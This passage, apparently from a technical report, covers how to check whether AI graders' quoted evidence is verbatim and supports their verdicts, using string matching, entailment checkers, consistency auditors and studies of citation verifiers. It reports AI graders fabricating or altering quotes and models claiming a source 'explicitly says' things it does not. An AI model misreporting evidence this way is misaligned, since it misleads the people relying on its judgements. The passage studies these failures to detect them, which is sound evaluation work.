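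Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because harmless changes can score lower than harmful ones. If the grader had written "You don't need to back up first" and the program split text at spaces, the best LCS similarity would be 6/8, or 0.75. The reversal scores 0.83, so no threshold on this measure can accept the faithful contraction and reject the reversal.

Liu and colleagues use LCS similarity with a threshold of 0.8, so their rule would accept the reversal and reject the contraction. This is less dangerous in their setting because they want to highlight a passage for a reader, who would see the "not" beside it. On 1,020 chemistry papers, their full method located 17,213 of 18,580 quotes (92.6%), against 43.6% for an ordinary text search. Reviewers from their own laboratory judged that 91.9% of the quotes were highlighted correctly. But the researchers planted no false quotes in the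 test, so these figures don't measure how many the method would accept.

A stricter rule has the same weakness. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows an edit distance, in tokens, of up to 15% of the quote's length, with a maximum of ten. If we count words as tokens, the six-word misquote fails because 15% of six is less than one. The seven-word version "You do need to back up first" passes because 15% of seven is just over one, and dropping "not" takes one edit. Looser limits brought little or no benefit in the paper's tests and took much longer to run.

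The passage the quote is compared with matters as much as the limit. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) compares the quote with the complete source passage and labels a matching ratio of 0.8 or higher "exact". A perfect copy of the backup answer's first sentence scores only about 0.57 by this method, because it is much shorter than the whole answer. A copy of the whole answer that leaves out "not" scores 0.98 and counts as exact.

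Some developers compare meanings instead of strings. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. *ResearchQA* rejected this method because an invented quote on the right topic would get numbers similar to those of real sentences in the source paper and pass.

Approximate matching is useful for finding the passage that a grader probably had in mind. It shouldn't pass a quote by itself.

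### The 1,343 quotes in TenetBench

Before collecting any answers, Anichkov and colleagues decided that when their grader found that an answer had done something forbidden, the grader's quote had to appear word for word in the answer in at least 95% of cases. Of the 1,343 quotes, an exact search missed three groups, leaving 837 that were verbatim.

| Quotes | Number | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
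| Verbatim | 837 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Different only in markdown | 288 | 0.214 | 0.838 |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 0.099 | 0.937 |
| Absent | 85 | 0.063 | 1.000 |

The grader therefore scored 0.623 under the declared rule and failed by a wide margin. The most tolerant rule accepts the quotes in the first three rows, which gives 1,258 of 1,343 quotes, or 0.937. The standard required 1,276, so the grader still fell 18 short.

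The running total of 0.838 is probably the most useful figure in the table. The declared rule was too strict, because asterisks have no bearing on whether a grader quoted honestly. The tolerant rule is too lenient, because the last 133 quotes it accepts were shortened or reordered, and some may have changed meaning. Shortening could remove a greeting or a "not". Reordering could harmlessly move an "if" clause to the front, or it could turn "Hall reported Hill" into "Hill reported Hall". The paper doesn't report how many of the 133 kept their meaning, but a person could read them all to find out.

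The researchers ran the same two rules on the data they released, which leave out five of the fifteen professional codes. The declared rule found 62.7% of quotes in the text. The tolerant rule found 95.1% of 1,120 quotes, which must be 1,065, one more than the standard required. The grader therefore met the standard only under the tolerant rule.

All these figures cover prohibitions, where a violation consists of words that someone can quote. They don't show how well the grader would quote evidence for other kinds of criteria.

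### Guards against a changed meaning

Similarity scores count how much differs. A guard looks at which words differ.

To check negations, the program collects words such as "not", "never", "without" and "unless" from the quote and from the complete source sentence. It flags the quote if the two lists don't match, treating "don't" and "do not" as equal. It needs the complete sentence because a search may match only the passage "need to back up first". The misquote "You need to back up first" differs from that passage only by the word "You", so the program would miss the missing "not".

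With the complete sentence, the record for the misquote looks like this:

```json
{
  "quote": "You need to back up first",
  "found_by": "approximate match",
  "source": "You do **not** need to back up first",
  "start": 40,
  "end": 76,
  "edit_similarity": 0.78,
  "missing_words": ["do", "not"],
  "flag": "negation"
}
```

The same guard is worth running on exact matches because it catches the clipped quote "need to back up first", which passes every string search. It also raises some false alarms. If an answer contains "Back up first, and do not unplug the phone", the guard flags the harmless quote "Back up first".

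The program should check numbers separately because changing one digit hardly affects a similarity score. One answer in the study by Zhang and colleagues gives a blood pressure target of "less than 130/80 mm Hg". Changing 130 to 180 makes the target dangerous, yet the edit similarity is still 0.95. The program should require the same numbers in the same order, each with the same unit. It should read the numbers and units before normalising the text, because normalisation can turn 10² into 102 and MW into mw.

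A one-letter error in a name can also change who a quote says did what, as in "Mr Hall signed the form" and "Mr Hill signed the form". This can matter in a transcript or a legal answer. A program can require every name in the quote to match the source exactly, but it first has to recognise the names, which is hard in languages that don't capitalise them.

No list of guarded words can cover every change that alters a quote's meaning. "Safe" can become "unsafe", "before" can become "after", and "must" can become "may". When a quote matches the text only approximately, a better approach is to list the harmless differences, such as contractions and corrected spelling, and send any quote with other differences to a reviewer.

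The reviewer should see the source passage in place of the grader's version. This doesn't fully fix the problem, because the grader may have based its verdict on the misquoted words. If a quote leaves out a "not", for example, that is a reason to check the verdict too.

A program shouldn't automatically change the verdict or score when it can't find a quote, as the evidence gate in the first version of RULERS did. *OpenNovelty* has a similar rule: if it has judged that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but can't verify a quote, it changes "can refute" to "cannot refute". An error in copying the quote therefore favours the new paper's author.

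### Short, repeated and misplaced quotes

The shorter the quote, the less a match proves. The word "First", for example, occurs in most sets of instructions. Liu and colleagues don't attempt approximate matching on quotes of fewer than five tokens, and a quote check for graders shouldn't either, because changing one word of a three-word quote changes a third of it. But a short quote can be excellent evidence. In the RULERS example, the grader supports a low mark for spelling with the four-word quote "oppurtunity of a lifetime". An exact match in a sentence the grader has cited by number is enough for a quote like this.

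If a quote matches several passages, *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* uses the closest match, or the first one if several are equally close. This keeps the output consistent, but the first occurrence may be the wrong one. The program should store all the matching positions and flag the quote if the choice between them could affect the verdict, for example when the criterion concerns what happened after a warning.

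Graders sometimes quote the criterion instead of the answer, since the prompt contains both. For example, a grader may return "back up before resetting", which is the criterion's wording. This quote would pass if the program searched the whole prompt.

A grader is more likely to quote something other than the answer when its prompt contains more additional material. The TenetBench grader received the answer along with sixteen other fields. In 700 of its verdicts, Anichkov and colleagues found that its explanations reused more words from the two fields about how the task threatened the clause than from the clause itself (0.258 against 0.157). Some of the 85 quotes absent from the answers may also have come from other fields, but the researchers don't report their sources. A program can check for this with little computation. When a quote isn't in the answer, the program searches the criterion,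 the user's question and the rest of the prompt, and records any match as "wrong source".

A translated quote fails every string search, even if the translation is accurate. A grader may translate its quotes when the rubric is in English and the graded text is in another language. Translating the quote back rarely recovers the exact wording, because a sentence has many correct translations. It is better to ask the grader for the original wording in one field and a translation in another, and to check only the original. If the quote is in a different language from the text, the program can report that as the reason the check failed and run the grader again.

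In transcripts with several speakers, the program should search each message separately and record who wrote it. If it joins the messages into one string, an approximate match can begin in the user's message and end in the assistant's, producing a sentence that nobody wrote. The rubric should state whose words count for each criterion, so the program can flag a quote from anyone else.

Speakers also repeat each other. If the assistant writes "You said you were told to back up first", the words are in the assistant's message but restate the user's claim. The quote passes the speaker check, and the problem is visible only in context.

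### Choosing a threshold and fixing it in advance

The check needs two thresholds. The first is how similar a passage must be to a quote before the program treats it as the quote's probable source. The second is the share of quotes that must pass before anyone trusts the grader, such as the 0.95 in TenetBench.

Choosing a threshold for approximate matching requires example quotes that people have labelled as faithful, altered in meaning or absent from the text. The sample should include only quotes that reach the approximate matching step, because quotes found by an exact search pass at any threshold. TenetBench had at most 218 quotes that reached this step.

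Real samples may contain few reversals, so the developer should also make some by deleting a "not" from genuine quotes, changing a digit or swapping two names. Quotes from other answers can serve as examples of quotes that are not in the text. The developer then runs the check, including its guards, at several thresholds and counts the false alarms and misses at each.

A reviewer can resolve a false alarm with a short look at the passage. A miss may never be noticed, so it makes sense to accept several false alarms to avoid one miss. Even if the check misses none of 100 altered quotes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The final figures should come from new examples, since a threshold will look better on the sample the developer used to choose it.

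After that, the rule, both thresholds and the set of texts should stay fixed, because changing them can change the result. TenetBench's quotes yield five different results, depending on the rule and the data: 0.623, 0.838 and 0.937 in the full study, and 0.627 and 0.951 in the released data. Only the last reaches 0.95. A researcher free to choose afterwards could have reported that one and claimed success. Anichkov and colleagues had archived their rule and threshold, so they had to report a failure, and they gave the tolerant figures beside it.

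Their rule also shows the problem with committing to a bad rule in advance. A trial on a few dozen answers would probably have shown that the grader drops markdown, and they could have adjusted the rule before the study began. The trial should use texts that aren't in the main study.

A fixed check can still be useless if it never flags anything. Another check in TenetBench tested whether requests borrowed wording from hidden fields. One of its thresholds was 0.10, but no request scored above 0.074, so that threshold flagged nothing. When the researchers extended the benchmark to English, a list of banned words was still in Russian, so it matched nothing and the program reported a pass. A quote check with a list of English negations would also fail silently on Russian answers. Before each run, the developer should run the check on quotes known to be bad, in the language of the graded texts,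 and confirm that it flags them.

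## Testing whether the quote supports the verdict

A string search won't flag the second grader's quote in the backup example, "A factory reset erases all local files", because those words do appear in the text. Checking whether a quote supports the verdict requires comparing meanings. Researchers who study citations in AI-written answers faced this problem earlier, and most of their method applies to graders too.

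### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* meets the standard for a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

The statement has to make sense by itself. In one of their examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can test that answer against a passage without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25. So they test a paraphrase that keeps its meaning outside the conversation, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the paraphrase, although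 the reader has to subtract one date from the other.

In human studies by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators first judged, without seeing the source, whether a statement was clear. The researchers found this step crucial because people who can see the source tend to use it to make sense of a vague statement. Annotators then saw the source and decided whether every part of the statement followed from it. A statement failed if it left out important context or changed even a slight detail.

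The standard is designed not to test whether the source is true. This suits grading, because many criteria require only a correct report of what the answer says. If an answer wrongly claims that a reset keeps the user's files, the statement "according to the answer, a reset keeps your files" is still correct.

### Citation recall and precision

Five people judged each example in that study, which is too slow for routine use. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave the job to an entailment model. Their benchmark, ALCE, tests systems that answer questions with citations. The entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns

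φ(premise, hypothesis) = 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise.

ALCE uses this function to compute two scores. The first, citation recall, measures whether the cited passages are enough to support the answer's statements. A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

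Citation precision measures whether each citation is useful. A citation *c* for a statement *s* is irrelevant if both of these hold:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0

φ(the other citations of *s*, *s*) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if it isn't irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1. The answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

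Here is a small case with three statements and four citations, all to a phone manual.

| Statement | Cited passages |
|---|---|
| A factory reset erases all local files. | A: "Resetting the phone deletes everything stored on it." B: "The reset option is in the Settings menu." |
| You can download synced photos again after a reset. | C: "Synced photos stay in your account, and you can download them after a reset." |
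| The reset takes ten minutes and needs a full battery. | D: "A reset takes ten minutes." |

The cited passages entail the first two statements but not the third, because nothing in D concerns the battery. Recall is therefore (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67.

A and C each entail their statement, so each has a precision of 1. B has a precision of 0, because it doesn't support its statement and A supports that statement without B. D also has a precision of 0, because its statement has a recall of 0. Precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.50.

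The irrelevance rule works well when passages support different parts of a statement. If a statement covers photos and contacts, and one passage supports each half, the rule counts neither as irrelevant, because the statement would not be fully supported without both. But if another passage already covers both halves, the rule counts a passage about photos alone as irrelevant, even though it supports half the statement. Gao and colleagues note that their entailment model can't detect partial support, so its precision scores are lower than human ones.

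For a grader, the verdict replaces the statement and the evidence spans replace the citations. A recall of 0 means that the quotes don't justify the verdict. Low precision suggests padding, which is likely when the prompt requires a fixed number of quotes, as the RULERS prompt does. A reviewer needs the result for each verdict, because an average over an essay doesn't show which verdict to reread.

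### The checkers in use now

ALCE used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model from 2022 that is now mainly of historical interest. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) traces the development of such models from FactCC in 2020 through SummaC and AlignScore to MiniCheck in 2024. MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at deciding whether a document supports a claim.

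In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. On 15 November, these models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against documents: Nimble from Bespoke Labs, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, Jev from TypeSafe and d1-ultra from Liquid AI. The best of them gets about one judgement in five wrong when supported and unsupported claims count equally.

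Hobbs and Hinson's own system, a commercial product, was statistically tied with the top system. It splits a claim into parts and sends each part to several models from different providers. It accepts a contradiction only if two models detect one, and it stores every answer so that a reviewer can trace the result.

A high rank on this leaderboard is weak evidence that a checker is suited to checking AI graders. The datasets contain claims from summaries, answers and similar texts, each labeled only "supported" or "not supported". A rubric verdict has a different form, so someone has to convert it into a claim before using the checker.

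### Rewriting a verdict as a hypothesis

The premise is the passage the quote check found, in its original wording and with enough context to understand it. The hypothesis is the criterion rewritten as a full statement about the graded text. For example, the criterion "Tells the user to back up before resetting" becomes "The answer tells the user to back up before resetting the phone."

Citation checkers are designed for premises that state facts, but a graded text can also meet a criterion by giving an instruction. "Back up your phone first" doesn't state that the answer tells the user to make a backup, so a checker that interprets it literally may find no entailment. The developer can prevent this by adding context to the quote: "An answer to a question about resetting a phone contains these words: 'Back up your phone first.'" This premise does entail that the answer tells the user to make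 a backup.

The simplest approach is to use one affirmative hypothesis per criterion for both passes and fails. A fail would otherwise need a negative hypothesis, such as "The answer does not tell the user to back up", which no single passage can entail. The program then compares the checker's label with the grader's verdict.

| Label | What the passage does | If the verdict is pass | If the verdict is fail |
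|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | meets the whole criterion | accept | flag |
| Partly supported | meets some required parts and is silent on others | flag | check that the other parts are missing |
| Not supported | meets no part, even if it is on the right topic | flag | check the grader's reason |
| Contradicted | conflicts with at least one part | flag | accept |

"Accept" means only that the quote supports the verdict, since text elsewhere may still count against that verdict. For a criterion that forbids something, the two verdict columns swap. For example, "The answer does not reveal the client's name" becomes the hypothesis "The answer reveals the client's name", and a passage that supports this hypothesis justifies a fail.

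For graders, the last label, contradiction, is worth keeping even though contradictions are rare in citation work, because a contradiction is the best evidence a quote can give for a fail. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a small checker, notes that contradictions are rare in claim verification in general. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the language model that judged the quotes found a contradiction in only 2 of 7,049 claims.

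Rewriting a criterion as a hypothesis must not change what the criterion requires. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a grading prompt with a rule for examples. Under this rule, if a criterion requires a warning about "unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps meets it. If the hypothesis required the answer to mention nausea, vomiting and constipation, the check would wrongly flag a correct pass. A person should read every rewritten hypothesis once before the developer locks it together with the rubric.

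The checker and the grader also need the same standard of proof. To test how stable verdicts were, Zhang, Li and colleagues added one of two instructions to the grading prompt. The conservative instruction was to count a requirement as met only if the response showed it directly, while the permissive one was to also accept what the response as a whole reasonably supported. If the checker is strict and the grader is permissive, the checker will flag many verdicts that follow the grader's instructions.

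### The backup quotes, checked

The table below shows how a careful checker should label the quotes from the backup example. The grader's verdict was a pass, and the hypothesis for every quote is that the answer tells the user to back up before resetting.

| Premise | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You need to back up first", as the first grader wrote it | supported | accepts a false pass |
| "You do **not** need to back up first if your photos are synced." | contradicted | flags it |
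| "A factory reset erases all local files." | not supported | flags it |
| "need to back up first", clipped from the second sentence | supported | accepts a false pass |

The first row shows why the support check must come after the quote check and must use the source text. If the program gives the support check the grader's wording instead, a fabricated quote is very likely to pass, because the grader wrote it to fit the verdict.

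A checker could justify labeling the second row "not supported" instead of "contradicted", because the sentence exempts only users with synced photos. Both labels flag the pass, but the judge's prompt in the clinical study settles such cases with a rule that a conflict on one point is enough for "contradicted".

The sentence about erased files is the hard case for a support check, because a lenient checker might call it partial support. The same prompt rules this out by defining "not supported" to include quotes that are "only topically related". Without such a definition, a checker can make the same mistake as the grader.

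### Where entailment fits badly

A criterion with several required parts needs a separate hypothesis for each. "Advises backing up both photos and contacts" becomes one hypothesis about photos and one about contacts. A pass requires support for both, while a fail requires only that one part is missing. If a checker sees the combined hypothesis instead, "partly supported" has to mean incomplete coverage. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) defines a text as partially supported when what it says is correct but it leaves out required content. The label therefore doesn't imply that the text contains an error.

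Judgements of quality are harder to check. Suppose the criterion is "has a friendly tone" and the grader quotes "Great question!" The quote is friendly, but whether the whole answer is friendly depends on the rest of the text and on how friendly the reader expects it to be. A checker asked whether the quote proves the verdict would have to apply its own threshold, so a disagreement would show only that the two models' thresholds differ. The checker can still check a description that the grader gives as its reason, such as "the answer calls the user careless", but a person then has to decide whether that makes the tone unfriendly.

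Other verdicts depend on knowledge that isn't in the graded text. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The source supports the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy. In grading, the problem arises whenever a criterion contains the word "correctly". A quote can show that an answer claims a reset erases all local files, but not that the claim is right. The developer can split such a criterion into two checks, using the quote to establish what the answer claims and a reference text, such as the phone's manual, to establish whether the claim is correct.

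Evidence can also be spread over several passages. One sentence might read "If your photos aren't synced, do step 4 first", and step 4 might read "Copy them to a computer". Neither passage is enough alone, but joined together they support the hypothesis for those users. ALCE joins passages this way when it measures recall. The method works for two or three passages but fails for criteria such as "keeps an overall focus", where the evidence is how all the paragraphs relate to each other.

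Support checks work worst on verdicts that something is missing. If the grader fails an answer because the advice is missing, the check can at best label the quoted sentence "not supported", and it would give almost any other sentence in the text the same label. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system that checks factual claims in peer reviews, reports claims of omission separately from other claims, and a support check for graders should do the same.

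### A small model, a second language model or an auditor

Three designs are available for the check, and they differ mainly in what the checker sees.

| Design | What it sees | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | a passage and a hypothesis | a probability of support | meaning that depends on the user's question |
| Second language model | the question, the criterion and the passage | one of the four labels, with a reason | anything outside the passage |
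| Consistency auditor | the whole text, the criterion, the grader's explanation and the verdict | consistent or inconsistent | an explanation that fits the verdict but is false |

The argument for using a small model is that it costs less to run. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* recommends small, cheap checkers because one AI-written response may contain many sentences to check. Rubrics also require many checks. Grading a thousand essays on 20 criteria, with one quote per criterion, takes 20,000.

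But small models can do poorly outside the task they were trained on. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims, and training it on similar data raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%. The same training added only about 4 and 6 percentage points on two other financial benchmarks. A developer who trains a checker on one rubric can't assume it will work on another.

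MiniCheck also accepts only a document and a claim, not a question. When *PremiseCheck* used it in place of the decision model Jev, the system became worse at finding factual errors in peer reviews. MiniCheck gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the premises that didn't concern omissions, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Only 308 of the 6,466 review comments contained factual errors, so many of those low scores were probably false alarms.

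A second language model can answer this question with any of the four labels. The judge prompt in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues is a good template. That judge first gives its reasoning, then copies the words in the quote that support the claim or reports that it found none, and only then chooses a label. If two labels seem to fit, it must choose the one that gives less credit. When a claim goes beyond its quote, the judge classifies the claim as either overstating a point in the quote or adding one that the quote doesn't contain. Graders make both mistakes. If the criterion requires the answer to insist on a backup, a grader that cites "You may want to back up" as support is overstating the quote. A grader that cites the line about erased files is adding a point, because that line contains no advice.

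This checker shouldn't see the grader's verdict or explanation, because a fluent justification could sway it. It should preferably be a different model from the grader, since a model that misread a passage once may misread it again. Adding more checkers has limits. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that language models disagreed about whether citations supported claims, and argues that a majority vote doesn't solve this. Each model has a different standard for what counts as support, and combining their votes doesn't show which standard is right. The developer needs cases labelled by people to determine that.

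### The critique-verdict consistency auditor

An auditor tests whether a grader's explanation fits its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues built one to study how the format of a grading prompt affects the quality of the judgements. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B grade answers to medical and scientific questions. The auditor, a larger model called GPT-OSS-120B, then read each answer, criterion, explanation and verdict.

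The auditor marks a "true" verdict as consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion. It marks a "false" verdict as consistent if the explanation identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. If the explanation is too vague to support the verdict, the auditor marks the verdict as inconsistent.

The tests covered eight settings, combining two graders, two subjects and two models that wrote the answers. In seven of the eight, true-or-false verdicts matched their explanations more often than scores from 0 to 10 did. Part of the difference may be that justifying a 7 rather than a 5 is harder than justifying a fail. The auditor also followed different rules for scores than for true-or-false verdicts. Judging all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time made the smaller grader substantially less consistent, while results for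 the larger one were mixed.

In seven of the eight settings, the auditor found higher consistency when the grader gave its verdict before its explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and the grader only has to write something that fits. High consistency is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is honest, although low consistency is still a useful warning.

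These results also suggest that asking for evidence before the verdict may have a drawback. Graders were more generous when they gave the verdict before the explanation. They correctly marked more of the met criteria as met, but fewer of the unmet ones as unmet. Of the three formats tested, including one with no explanation, verdict first had the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a wrong explanation and then follow it. The explanations were free prose, and a grader that first has to copy out real passages may be less likely to make this mistake. Still, a developer should test both orders on their own grader.

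GPT-OSS-120B was both the auditor and one of the three models whose majority vote supplied the "correct" verdicts, so a systematic error by that model could affect both the consistency and accuracy measurements. The consistency rates also don't show how often the auditor was wrong.

In the backup example, the auditor should catch the second grader's mistake, because "The answer warns that all files will be erased" doesn't justify a pass on a criterion about backups. But suppose the first grader explains its pass with "The answer tells the user to back up first". This explanation supports the verdict but is false. The auditor might notice, since it also has the answer, but it is instructed to check only whether the explanation supports the verdict.

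An auditor therefore can't replace a check of the quote. It is most useful where there is no quote to check. When a grader fails an answer and gives the reason "neither sentence advises a backup", the auditor can confirm that this reason would justify a fail, but a person or another check has to confirm that the reason is true.

### How much context to show

If the checker is given too little context, it rejects sound quotes. Suppose the user asks "Should I back up first?" and the answer begins "Yes, before anything else." That quote is excellent evidence for a pass, but without the question the checker can't tell what "Yes" refers to. This is the George Harrison problem again, except that the passage is unclear instead of the statement. Too little context can also let bad quotes through, as "need to back up first" shows.

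Some quotes are too short to support the verdict, and changing the grader's prompt can fix this. In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction, from asking for a short quote to asking for one that supports every point of the claim. The share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotes became about 27% longer.

A checker that sees too much of the graded text stops checking the quote. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a judge reads the full text of a cited paper, finds the strongest passage and decides whether the paper supports a claim. This works for a citation to a whole paper, but using it to check a grader's quote would mean grading the text again. Suppose an answer contains good advice about backups in its fifth paragraph, but the grader quotes the line about erased files. A checker with the whole answer would find the advice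 and return "supported" without revealing that the quote was irrelevant. The verdict is right in this case, so the second grading has some value, but it shows only that two graders agree.

The checker can read the sentences around a quote without treating them as evidence. In the clinical study, the judge's prompt applies this rule to the user's question, which it labels "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE". In a support check, the program can mark the quoted words, and the prompt can tell the checker to use the surrounding sentences only to work out what those words mean. The checker then copies out the words it relied on, and a string search confirms that they appear in the quote.

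A developer can test whether the checker's label depends on the quote by borrowing ALCE's rule for irrelevant citations. The program deletes the quote, leaves the context in place and runs the check again. If the label is still "supported", the context was enough without the quote, and a reviewer should read both. Sometimes this is a false alarm because a neighbouring sentence repeats the quoted advice.

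A reasonable starting point is the complete sentence that contains the quote, one sentence on each side, the speaker's name and the user's question. If the checker flags that it's unclear what the passage refers to, the program can add the rest of the paragraph and try again. This is enough context to restore the "not" before "need to back up first".

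## Measuring the errors of the support check

A developer runs the support checker on quotes whose correct labels people have already decided, to estimate how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses bad quotes.

People can label whether the grader's real quotes support its verdicts, ideally without seeing the checker's answers, which might sway them. A good grader may produce too few bad quotes to test the checker. The developer can then plant errors, as for the quote check, by replacing a sound quote with a passage that doesn't support the verdict.

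The result depends largely on how hard the planted errors are to detect. Suppose the sound quote is "Back up your phone before you reset it". If the developer replaces it with a sentence about baking bread, almost any checker will notice. "A factory reset erases all local files" is harder to catch because it is about the same subject.

### Citations moved to the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted errors at three levels of difficulty in real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. These citations name an earlier case, and often a page, as support for a legal claim. Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then answered yes or no on whether the text supported the claim, and gave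 a reason.

| Level | What the citation pointed to instead | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Medium | another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Hard | another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each source without seeing the expected answers, and on average they agreed with 88% of those answers for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the moved citations may therefore still have been sound, but probably too few to explain the drop at the hard level. The figures for briefs are also less certain. At most 145 citations in the briefs included a page number, so the margin of error is at least six to eight percentage points either way.

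The hard level is the closest to grading because a graded text usually has one subject, so a grader that picks the wrong sentence will usually pick one on the right topic. A developer who tests only with quotes from unrelated texts will get a score near 100% and learn very little about how often the check fails in grading.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5 caught more hard errors than GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than either of the smaller Claude models. On court opinions, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's catch rate from 49% to 60% and lowered its false alarm rate from 16% to 13%.

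### Why the models accepted the wrong page

Verma concludes that the models treated a shared topic as support. In one example, the citation for a rule about reading statements in context pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that isn't on the page. In about two thirds of its misses at the hard level, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't.

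Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 read these published opinions in training and recalled what the case says on another page. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. If memory caused many of the misses, a support checker for graders might do better than these figures suggest, because no model has memorised a new student essay.

A string search would have caught many of the misses. Some of the legal paragraphs quoted the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these at the hard level, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

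A checker is even less reliable when it has no source to read. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had three LLM judges rate how verifiable medical answers were, without giving them data on the citations. The judges rated how well referenced the text looked, not whether the references were real. Their agreement was slightly below chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.09).

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because the case was on the right topic. Every configuration caught more hard errors, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but also raised more false alarms, by 1 to 25 points.

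The paper concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective. That seems too harsh, since for 13 of the 14 configurations the gain on court opinions was larger than the rise in false alarms. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common bad quotes are.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a grader returns 1,000 quotes, 950 sound and 50 bad. The table applies the error rates that Verma measured for three models, using the original prompt and the hard errors in court opinions.

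| Checker | Bad quotes caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | no flags |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 39 | 93% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 105 | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 332 | 65% | 8% |

The checker that accepts every quote has the highest accuracy, even though it is useless because it catches no bad quotes. Sound quotes outnumber bad ones 19 to 1 here, so accuracy mostly measures performance on sound quotes.

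The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of quotes that are bad (*b*), the share of bad quotes that the checker catches (*c*), and the share of sound quotes that it flags (*a*).

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

If half the quotes were bad, 90% of Claude Opus 4.6's flags would be right instead of 32%, with no change in the model. So a test set that is half bad quotes, though convenient for measuring misses, is a poor guide to how far to trust a flag in ordinary use.

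Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad quotes caught and the share of sound quotes accepted, is a better summary. The checker that accepts everything scores 50%, GPT-4o 63%, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. But balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, even though in this example a one-point rise in the false alarm rate adds 9.5 wrong flags and a one-point rise in the catch rate catches only 0.5 more bad quotes.

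With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch seven or eight more bad quotes and raise about ten more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch nine more bad quotes but would also raise 233 more false alarms.

### Model size, cost and bias

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges on a long report that covers 25 topics and cites web pages. They edited about 60% of its claims, using 19 kinds of planted error. In one of these errors, the claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that describes it as infinite, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim. There were 624 pairs of claim and citation, and each needed one decision on relevance and one on support, for a total of 1,248.

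To set the correct labels, six language models voted on every decision. A person then reviewed all the votes and settled the 378 decisions on which the models had split. The sources supported only 18.4% of the claims, although the researchers had left about 40% unedited. Many of the unedited claims must therefore have been unsupported too, so a developer can't assume that a source supports a claim just because nobody edited it.

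Price was a poor guide to quality. Per decision, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 49 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model, while GPT-5-mini cost about twice as much as GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but the 95% confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. The overlap doesn't prove that the judges are equally good, because they all judged the same pairs, and comparing their answers directly might reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show.

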